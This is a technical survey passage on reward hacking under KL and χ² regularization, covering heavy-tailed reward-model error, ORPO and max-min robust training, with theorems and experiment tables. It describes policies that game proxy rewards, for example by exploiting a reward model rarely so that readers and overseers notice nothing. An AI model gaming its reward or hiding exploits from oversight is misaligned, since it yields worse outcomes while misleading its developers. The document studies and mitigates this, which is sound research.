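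If errors on the reference policy's output are normal with standard deviation σ, the same inequality applied to the error guarantees that any rise in proxy reward above σ · sqrt(2 · KL) is a real improvement. This is the bound from Pinsker's inequality with σ in place of the maximum error B, and it holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence limits neither the true reward nor the error. When a commenter asked about this case under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post that preceded the paper, the reply was that almost anything could happen, including a finite true reward with an infinite error, or the reverse.

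### From scores to a language model

Theorem 1 relies on moving probability between scores, but a policy can only choose actions, so in some environments no policy could produce the required distribution. For example, a gambler can buy a lottery ticket but cannot make it more likely to win.

Theorem 3 shows that a language model does not have this problem, because each token it chooses is added to the text with certainty and the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor, and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with the same score keep their relative odds, so the KL divergence between the new and original response distributions equals the divergence between their score distributions. The policy then gives each next token its conditional probability under the new distribution,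 given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives exactly that response's probability under the new distribution.

Suppose all the exploiting responses open with a token that no ordinary response uses. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy picks this token 1% of the time. After the first token, it follows the reference policy exactly, so the entire divergence comes from the first token. A user who read a few dozen responses would probably see nothing unusual.

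The theorem does not cover agents whose actions have random consequences. The earlier post left such environments for later work.

### Stronger optimization with independent errors

A designer may want to optimize hard and accept a larger divergence. Theorem 4 states that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The theorem's statement does not mention independence, but the paper says in its discussion that it is required.

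Independence matters because the tilt multiplies each probability by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent, the factor for the error has no effect on the distribution of V, so the true reward rises as much as it would without the error at the same β. Suppose both are normal, with standard deviation 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error. At β = 1, the true reward rises by 1 and the error by 4. The divergence is 2.5 nats, compared with 0.5 nats without the error. Most of the divergence comes from raising the error, but the true reward still improves. For an exactly exponential tail, the tilt exists only above a certain β, so β can approach zero only if the tail is somewhat lighter.

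Theorems 5 and 6 model optimization as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, rather than as applying a KL penalty. Both assume that the true reward and the error are independent. In Theorem 5, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and the tail of the true reward is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. As t rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to its value before selection. In Theorem 6, the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, and the average true reward grows without limit as t rises, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

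The difference comes from how much a higher true reward helps a response reach the threshold. With a t⁻³ tail and a threshold of 1,000, a response with a true reward of 2 needs an error above 998, which is only 0.6% more likely than the error above 1,000 that a response with a true reward of 0 needs. Selection therefore hardly favors the better response. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1 and the threshold is 10, the better response needs an error above 8, which is about 80 million times more likely than an error above 10, so selection overwhelmingly favors it. The proof of Theorem 5 also has to rule out high proxy rewards that come mainly from the true reward or from moderate amounts of both true reward and error. These cases are too rare to matter when the error has the heavier tail.

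El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They studied a true reward distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, which falls between the conditions of Theorems 5 and 6, the average true reward rises as selection on the proxy becomes stricter, then levels off at 0.58 if the error has mean 1 and at 0.90 if it has mean 0.1. With a power-law error, the average rises and then drops back to about where it started. By their rough rule for power-law errors, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.99.

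Kwa and colleagues tested this pattern by simulating best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 samples and independent errors. In most cases, the true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the proxy was good by ordinary standards. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising as n grew. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal and two kinds of power law), it usually rose until n was between 100 and 1,000, then declined. This decline occurred even though best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely and so can't reproduce the policies of Theorem 1.

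### Errors that depend on the true reward

The theorems about strong optimization assume that the reward model's error is independent of the answer's true quality, which is probably false for real reward models. For example, a model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on them, and long answers may also be worse.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise there is no error. A proxy reward of 10 then nearly always comes from a response whose true reward is between −1 and 1, because an error of 10 is only five standard deviations from the mean, while a true reward of 10 would be ten. As the proxy threshold for selecting responses rises, their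 average true reward therefore cannot settle above 1.

The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because responses in the band with higher true reward are still more likely to reach the threshold. The conclusion still holds. At a threshold of 10, the average true reward is about 0.57. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 at every level of true reward, the average would be about 2.1 and would keep growing. If the band with errors instead lies between −3 and −2, the average true reward tends to −2, well below its original value of 0, even though the error is still light-tailed and unbiased.

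Kwa and colleagues explain the decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured by dependence between the reward model's error and the true reward. Errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward should not cause a decline, and the errors of the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They suggest that training toward high error may activate features of the reward model that are associated with low true reward. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models of Gao and colleagues may have had heavy-tailed errors.

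Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyzed a true reward and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Above a high threshold t, the average true reward is approximately

t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The proof covers a > b, which guarantees that a + c, the covariance between the true reward and the proxy, is positive. Selecting for a higher proxy therefore keeps raising the true reward, so jointly normal errors cannot explain a rise followed by a fall in true reward.

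Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a simple kind of dependence that can. Correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores. The correct ones score higher on average, but the scores of the incorrect ones vary more. With a few samples, the highest score usually belongs to a correct answer. With many, it belongs to an incorrect one, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

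n = exp(gap² / (2 · difference²)),

where the gap is between the two means and the difference is between the two standard deviations. If the gap is 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If they are 1 and 2, it happens at about 7.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) looked for this pattern in the highest scores of 13 reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two that Kwa and colleagues tested. On a programming benchmark, the incorrect answers with top scores tended to be polished rather than malformed. The result depended on which model wrote the answers. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the success rate of best-of-32 was 1.1 percentage points below its peak for answers by Llama 3 8B and 17.8 points below for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. A designer therefore cannot check the tail of a reward model with one reference policy and assume the result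 holds for others.

Heavy-tailed error can also do much more damage when it depends on the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail where the true reward is lower. Selecting for high proxy reward then drives the true reward toward minus infinity. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, very large errors occur mainly where the true reward is close to its minimum of zero, so selection drives the true reward toward zero. This decline is faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is when the error depends on the true reward.

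### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also sampled 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from the chat model Llama 2 7B and scored them with Starling.

They judged the tails mainly from probability plots, which plot the sorted scores against the values expected in a sample of the same size from a chosen distribution. A straight line means the distribution fits. On an exponential plot, a heavy tail bends upward ever more steeply, and a tail lighter than exponential bends downward.

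They also used the Hill estimator, which averages log(score/cutoff) over the k largest scores, where the cutoff is the next largest score. For a power-law tail t^(−α), the result settles near 1/α, so a t⁻³ tail gives about 0.33. For a light tail, it drifts toward zero as k shrinks. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that a small k uses only the true extremes but makes the estimate noisy.

Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normal, the exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate did not settle. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. One outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which by itself would suggest a tail like t⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues still considered this result consistent with light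 tails, and they gave more weight to the Llama responses because nobody would use a random policy as a reference.

The probability plots are better evidence than the Hill estimate, which depends on the zero point of the scale. That point is arbitrary for a reward model. If the top two scores are 5 and 4 and the cutoff is 3, the estimate is 0.40. Adding ten points to every score only moves the zero point, but it reduces the estimate to 0.11.

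Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether such a fit was stable across thresholds. Zhou's own experiments, on the toxicity of model outputs, show that tail estimates can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to raise its tail index (the quantity that the Hill estimator measures) by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 also appeared to have very heavy tails, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2. The index fell to around zero or slightly below when Zhou converted the scores to log odds and looked further into the tail.

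The main weakness of the Starling test was probably not its sample size but the possibility that the tail changes shape beyond the sample. By the formula Zhou uses, a fit to the top 5% of 16,000 scores would have a standard error of about 0.035, which is enough to distinguish a light tail from t⁻³. But the most extreme of 16,000 responses is roughly a one-in-16,000 event, while the policies in the table exploit responses with a probability of one in a billion or less. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched automatically for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

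Later measurements agree with theirs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) drew 5,000 scores from the newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails closely followed a normal distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models look light-tailed on prompts like the ones in their training data.

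All these tests measured the proxy reward, because the error can't be observed without the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for the error to be heavy-tailed when the proxy is not, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the possibility more seriously. If a reward model gives an ordinary score of 1 to a response whose true reward is −1,000, the error is 1,001, but it doesn't show up in the distribution of scores. This kind of error is less dangerous than an inflated score, because the policy gets no extra reward for producing disastrous responses, but the tests do not rule it out.

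Heavier tails seem more likely outside the scoring of chat responses. The earlier post mentions financial returns, physics simulators with flaws that an agent can exploit for rewards thousands of times larger than normal, and judges that an agent could persuade to write down an enormous number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with a proxy that underestimated how quickly users become attached to what they are shown. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, proxy and true reward had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy reward had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward available was 56,539. The errors in the proxy looked heavy-tailed.

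### Whether training finds such policies

A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum, Z is finite, and no distribution of scores is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. If the largest possible score is in the millions, every row of the table is still approximately achievable. The finite range matters more when the maximum is low. If all scores above 100 were reduced to 100, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of about 1 nat.

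The theorems prove that these policies exist, but not that training would reach them. Kwa and colleagues note that they are only one family of policies with high reward. Training without a KL cap may let both the reward and the divergence grow, and the true reward could then grow as well. Training also has to sample extreme responses before it can reinforce them. If a response above the threshold has a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples a million responses from the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of producing one.

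A reader of the earlier post objected that extreme rewards would be visible in training, because such a rare response could change the policy only if its reward were a huge outlier. The reply conceded that detection would be difficult, not impossible as the post had first claimed. The remaining concern was about future training methods that optimize well in situations the system never meets in training, or that are too opaque for people to notice outliers. Logging the highest rewards seems an easy precaution in any case.

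A policy can reach an exploit without sampling it by luck if the reward rises gradually along the way. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using PPO and an adaptive penalty with a KL target of 0.5. They used a reward model as the true reward and, to form the proxy, added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. The researchers had planted an exploit that ordinary text already contains in small amounts, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how likely it is with an unmodified reward model.

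They also argue informally, without a proof, that a KL cap or an adaptive penalty makes the failure more likely. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how large the error is each time. If 1% of its responses exploit the proxy, each with an error of one million, they add 10,000 to the average proxy reward. Reducing that rate from 1% to 0.9% lowers the average by 1,000, while giving up one point of quality on every response lowers it by only 1. With a limited KL budget, the policy therefore gets more proxy reward by sacrificing quality than by exploiting the proxy less.

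Zhang and colleagues tested artificially heavy tails in a fuller training setup. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the gold standard. To make the tail heavier, they raised each score's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

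The experiment shows that a proxy with the right ranking can still be dangerous if its scale is wrong. It does not isolate the effect of the tail, because the 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256 while β stays at 1, which makes the penalty much weaker relative to high rewards. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead gave the same qualitative result, so the power transformation alone is less likely to be responsible.

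### Bounding the reward or the density ratio

The most direct remedy is to bound the reward of each response. The exponential tilt then always exists, and a rare response can no longer outweigh all the others by having an enormous score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does this by applying a sigmoid function to the difference between the response's score and that of a response from the reference policy. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the first response to the second. A score difference of 5 gives 0.993 and a difference of 1,000 gives almost 1, so an extreme error adds less than 0.01 to the reward of a good response.

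The bound has to apply to each response's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. Extreme responses still count fully in the average, so a policy can bring the bounded term close to its upper limit with almost no divergence. After that, only the penalty matters, and all nearly optimal policies have about the same true reward as the reference policy.

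Clipping replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit. It has long been common in training agents to play Atari games, where changes in score are clipped to between −1 and 1, and it would have prevented the failure in the PPO experiment. But clipping can introduce error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped profits would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both were beyond the limit. A bounded reward can also still be wrong. The chatbot with three responses had an error of at most 9, yet its true reward collapsed under a weak KL penalty.

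The earlier post suggests limiting the density ratio as an alternative. If no response may be more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, a policy maximizes proxy reward by producing only the top 1% of responses. With the t⁻³ tail, these have an average proxy reward of 7.0, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy, so the gains are no longer unlimited. χ² divergence is also highly sensitive to large density ratios. For the policy with a threshold of 1,000, it is about 100,000, while the KL divergence is 0.15 nats.

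## Chi-squared regularization of the states a policy visits

A KL penalty on actions grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, and it covers the actions a policy chooses but not the states those actions lead to. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed to fix both weaknesses by penalizing the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the learned policy and the reference policy. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The average reward over this distribution is the policy's return, up to a constant factor, so a policy with the same occupancy measure as the reference policy also gets the same true reward.

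### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the behavior they expect. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together among ordinary drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns. In the simulation, a policy trained on average speed stops a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely but the cars waiting on the ramp never arrive.

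Under an older definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, which makes nearly every proxy hackable. The new definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and most learned reward models meet this requirement. If a model's mean squared error on that behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. Under the new definition, a policy that trains past its peak true reward and loses most of its gain has not hacked the reward as long as its true reward stays above the reference policy's.

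For the chatbot with three responses, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.61. The proxy is still hackable because the policy that maximizes it earns a true reward of −5.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz bound

Let e be the proxy's error and ē its average under the reference policy, and write μ and μ₀ for the occupancy measures of the trained and reference policies. Training shifts the average error by

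Σ (μ − μ₀) · (e − ē),

where subtracting the constant ē makes no difference to the sum. Now multiply and divide each term by the square root of μ₀:

Σ [sqrt(μ₀) · (e − ē)] · [(μ − μ₀)/sqrt(μ₀)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Here the first sum of squares is the variance of the error under the reference policy. The second is Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, which is another way to write the χ² divergence. Therefore

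shift in average error ≤ σₑ · sqrt(χ²),

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the error on the reference policy's own behavior. The bound from Pinsker's inequality required the largest error anywhere.

In the chatbot example, σₑ is 0.284. The exponential tilt at β = 2 has a χ² divergence of 0.0657, so the average error can grow by at most 0.0729. The proxy reward rises by 0.0731, slightly more than this bound, so the true reward must have improved. The bound from Pinsker's inequality was 0.92.

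The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is sharper because it defines the error differently. Put both rewards on a common scale by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy, and let r be their correlation (a number, unlike the reward function r(y)). The theorem treats Z̃ − rZ as the error, which is the part of the proxy that a linear prediction from the true reward leaves unexplained. Its variance is 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². The same inequality then gives, after rearranging,

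(rise in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(rise in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − sqrt((1 − r²) · χ²)].

For the tilt at β = 2, this guarantees a rise in true reward of at least 0.0166. The actual rise is 0.0197.

### From the bound to a penalty

A designer who cannot observe the true reward can still maximize the right-hand side. Removing the constants leaves the objective

average proxy reward − λ · sqrt(χ²), with λ = σ_proxy · sqrt(1 − r²).

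If the proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward, λ is zero and no penalty is needed. As the correlation falls to zero, λ rises to σ_proxy. At that strength, the penalty is at least as large as any gain in proxy reward from departing from the reference, because Cauchy–Schwarz limits that gain to σ_proxy · sqrt(χ²).

For the chatbot, with λ = 0.248, the best policy under this objective gives the good response 94.8% of the time and the exploiting one 5.2% of the time, for a true reward of 0.69. No KL penalty achieved a true reward above about 0.105. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 2.4 nats, but an exponential tilt with the same divergence gives the exploiting response about 43% of the time, for a true reward of −1.9. The good response starts at 9%, so it can become at most 11 times as likely, which adds little to the χ² penalty. The exploiting response could become 1,000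 times as likely, but the χ² penalty grows too large for most of that increase to be worthwhile.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits. For any correlation strictly between zero and one, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy gets a positive lower bound. In these examples, part of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which the policy cannot choose. A language model cannot choose its prompts either. If a proxy's scores vary widely between prompts for reasons unrelated to the true reward, λ rises, and the penalty may outweigh any gain from better responses.

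### Similar actions, different states

In one test environment, an FDA-approved simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy controls insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two look similar at each step, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states is therefore large even though a penalty on actions is small.

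They also consider penalties that average a divergence between action distributions over time and scale it by a fixed increasing function. They prove that for any such penalty using a divergence from a broad family that includes KL and χ², there is an environment with a positively correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

The proof centers on two states, A and B. The agent almost always starts in A, and once it moves to B it stays there. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, and the proxy reverses these values. Two other states, where the rewards agree, make the proxy positively correlated with the true reward. Suppose the reference policy leaves A with 1% probability per step and the new policy with 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions in A is only 0.004 nats. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time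 spent in B rises from 50% to 67%, and the average true reward across the two states falls from 0 to −0.33.

The theorem's case against action penalties is limited, because its proof depends on choosing the discount factor after the penalty is fixed. In this example, summing the action divergences along the discounted trajectory, instead of averaging them, gives 0.13 nats. This sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, which is about 0.06 nats here, so a strong enough action penalty does limit drift in the visited states. However, it also restricts changes in action that would have had no lasting effect.

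For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, occupancy and action divergences are equal, because the response does not affect which prompt comes next. With KL, they remain equal when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ once developers train language models on long conversations or tool use.

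### Estimating the divergence

In a complex simulator, no simple formula gives the share of time a policy spends in each state. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), the algorithm in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore estimates the density ratio μ/μ₀ with a discriminator, a network trained to classify whether a state-action pair came from the trained policy or the reference. If a pair is nine times as common under the trained policy as under the reference, an ideal discriminator gives odds of 9 to 1 that it came from the trained policy. The logarithm of those odds, d, equals log(μ/μ₀).

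In each round, ORPO collects trajectories from both policies and updates the discriminator. It estimates χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the trained policy's samples, and then subtracts

λ · exp(d)/sqrt(χ²)

from the proxy reward at each step. Finally, it updates the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards. The division by sqrt(χ²) comes from differentiating the square root in the objective.

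The exponential magnifies any error in d, so the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating χ² and clipped the penalty at each step. Discarding the largest ratios lowers the estimate of χ², which strengthens the penalty. Clipping weakens the penalty on the most overrepresented states and actions, which should receive the largest penalty under the theorem. Training crashed without clipping, but changing the limit tenfold in either direction made little difference.

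### Results in five environments

The experiments covered three tasks besides traffic and glucose. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. In the language-model task, the policy has 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million, and the true reward comes from a reward model with 8 billion.

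Laidlaw and colleagues trained with five random seeds for every penalty and coefficient. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better for all scores.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
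| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ², states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

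The glucose environment gives the clearest evidence for penalizing divergence in the states a policy visits. No action penalty beat the reference policy there, while the best occupancy penalty recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward. The choice of divergence mattered little, since switching from KL to χ² on states and actions added only 1.3 to an improvement of 23.7. In the gridworld, χ² made the larger difference. It even beat training on the true reward, so the true-reward result isn't a strict upper limit.

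The KL penalty on visited states did best in the pandemic simulator, although its results varied more between seeds than those of the χ² penalty. Every penalty there did far worse than training on the true reward. In the traffic environment, action penalties already achieved most of the possible gain, and results for the KL penalty on states varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds.

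In the language-model experiment, χ² scored only slightly higher than KL (16.94 ± 0.07 against 16.81 ± 0.27), a gap of about half the spread between KL runs. Its reliability is a stronger argument for χ². When GPT-4o mini compared each trained model with the reference, the χ² models won between 52% and 54% of the time, while one of the five KL models won only 12%. χ² also improved on the reference at five of the tested coefficients, which spanned a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two. A wider range of safe coefficients makes it easier to choose one when the designer cannot measure the true reward.

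That designer could not have reproduced the table, because the researchers used the true reward to select each coefficient. Their choices also differ from what the theorem seems to imply. In all four environments other than the language model, the best χ² penalty had a λ of 0.2 times σ_proxy, which the formula gives only for a correlation of 0.98. Stronger penalties were not always safer. In the glucose task, χ² on states and actions with λ equal to σ_proxy gave −113.3, much worse than the reference, although in theory such a penalty would have kept the policy at the reference. Noise in the discriminator's estimates is one possible explanation.

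### Power-law errors

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound requires the error to have finite variance. The construction that defeats a KL penalty shows why. In it, a policy raises the total probability of scores above t from p(t) to c/t. The density ratio for those scores is c/(t · p(t)), and averaging it gives a χ² divergence of about c²/(t² · p(t)). If p(t) = t^(−α), this is c² · t^(α−2). The table shows the result for c = 10.

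| Threshold t | χ² for a tail of t^(−3) | χ² for a tail of t^(−1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 0.1 |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 |

With the t^(−3) tail, the χ² divergence is about c² · t, so it grows as the threshold rises. No other policy can achieve the same gain with an arbitrarily small χ² divergence. If scores start at 1, their standard deviation is 0.87, and any policy that raises the average by 15 must have a χ² divergence of at least 300. If the proxy were nothing but error with this tail, a λ of 0.87 or more would ensure that no departure from the reference raised the penalized objective, which no KL coefficient, however large, can do.

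A t^(−1.5) tail has a finite mean but an infinite variance. As the threshold t grows, the χ² divergence, about c²/sqrt(t), shrinks to zero, while the average proxy reward still rises by about 30. At a threshold of 10⁸, the divergence is 0.01. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, Cauchy–Schwarz limits its change to 0.1, so nearly all of the proxy gain is error and catastrophic Goodhart returns. The formula for λ would give an infinite coefficient, but a designer might never notice, because every finite sample has a finite variance.

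χ² therefore protects against many heavy-tailed errors that defeat KL, including lognormal errors and power laws with an exponent above 2. None of the experiments in *Correlated Proxies* set out to test such tails.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimizes one proxy and relies on a penalty to compensate for the proxy's errors. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions, which is a max-min problem.

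The worst case has an exact formula. On the standardized scale, the true reward equals r times the proxy plus sqrt(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. An imaginary adversary picks the remainder. Let g be the rise in the standardized proxy reward. The density ratio has a variance of χ² under the reference policy, and g² of this variance lies in the direction of the proxy, where the adversary has no freedom. The worst possible change in true reward, in standard deviations, is therefore

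r · g − sqrt(1 − r²) · sqrt(χ² − g²).

ORPO's bound lacks the g² term and is looser. For the chatbot at β = 2, the new formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.0197, and it rises by exactly that amount. The bound is exact here because, with three responses, only two reward functions have the required average, spread and correlation, and the true reward is the worse of them for this policy. The policy that maximizes the worst case gives the exploiting response 4.3% of the time and has a true reward of 0.74, compared with 0.69 under ORPO's objective.

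Liu and colleagues also criticized how ORPO works in practice. Its coefficient was selected using the true reward, which a designer would not have, and its discriminator gets too few updates to recognize some states and actions that the reference policy never visits. To separate the discriminator problem from the choice of objective, they trained a version of ORPO with many more discriminator updates, which raised the training time on the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37.

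The table gives their average true rewards, with glucose again in thousands. The last two columns give the worst-case return in standard deviations above or below the reference policy, leaving out states and actions identified as new.

| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, more discriminator training | Max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
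| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every setting, often by a huge factor. ORPO still did better on the true reward in traffic, the gridworld and the language-model task. Max-min training plausibly gives up some true reward for robustness, since the true reward need not be the worst one that fits the correlation. In the language-model task, averaging five reward models did worse than either method, scoring 16.12.

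A more serious problem is that every max-min policy in the table has a worst-case score below zero, which is what a policy that copied the reference would score. Training therefore did not improve the objective over the starting point, and the formula does not guarantee that any of these policies is better than the reference. Their true rewards did improve, but the guarantee does not explain that improvement.

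A second version of the method narrows the adversary's choices by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. A designer can inspect the adversary's weights to see which features the policy could exploit. This version scored −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic simulator, better than the general version in both. It also beat the general version in both simulators in worst-case tests restricted to weighted sums of features. When the tests included features absent from training, its advantage disappeared in traffic and shrank by about half in the pandemic simulator.

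The results of both ORPO and max-min training are sensitive to the chosen value of r. In traffic, Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r for max-min training, and only 0.3 and 0.4 led to policies that beat the reference. Implementation also seems to matter. In the gridworld, Liu and colleagues' ORPO runs with coefficients from 0.021 to 0.050 all earned true rewards below 1, while Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 at 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.050.

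Liu and colleagues suggest collecting true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behavior, estimating r from it and using the lower end of a confidence interval. This works poorly when the important errors are rare. A sample of 100 chatbot responses would probably contain no exploiting response. The proxy is exactly right about the other two responses, so if both appear in the sample, the estimated correlation is 1. The formula then sets λ to zero, and the unpenalized policy gives the exploiting response every time.

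### Improvement far from the reference

Even with a perfect estimate of r, a χ² penalty discourages good behavior that the reference policy rarely shows. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) raises this objection to methods that keep a policy near a safe reference, and proposes screening the training data instead. When the observed reward for a new experience differs from a learned reward model's prediction, the algorithm simulates a short period of training with that experience and another without it. It scores the two resulting policies with its current reward and value estimates, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score.

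In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The main experiments did not compare it with ORPO. Instead of a safe reference policy, the method requires an initial dataset free of reward hacking. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions of the environment without the exploit, which is possible only when the designer already knows what the exploit is. In their tomato-watering task, they also gave the algorithm a model of the environment without the misleading observations.

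## Chi-squared preference optimization: offline theory applied to language models

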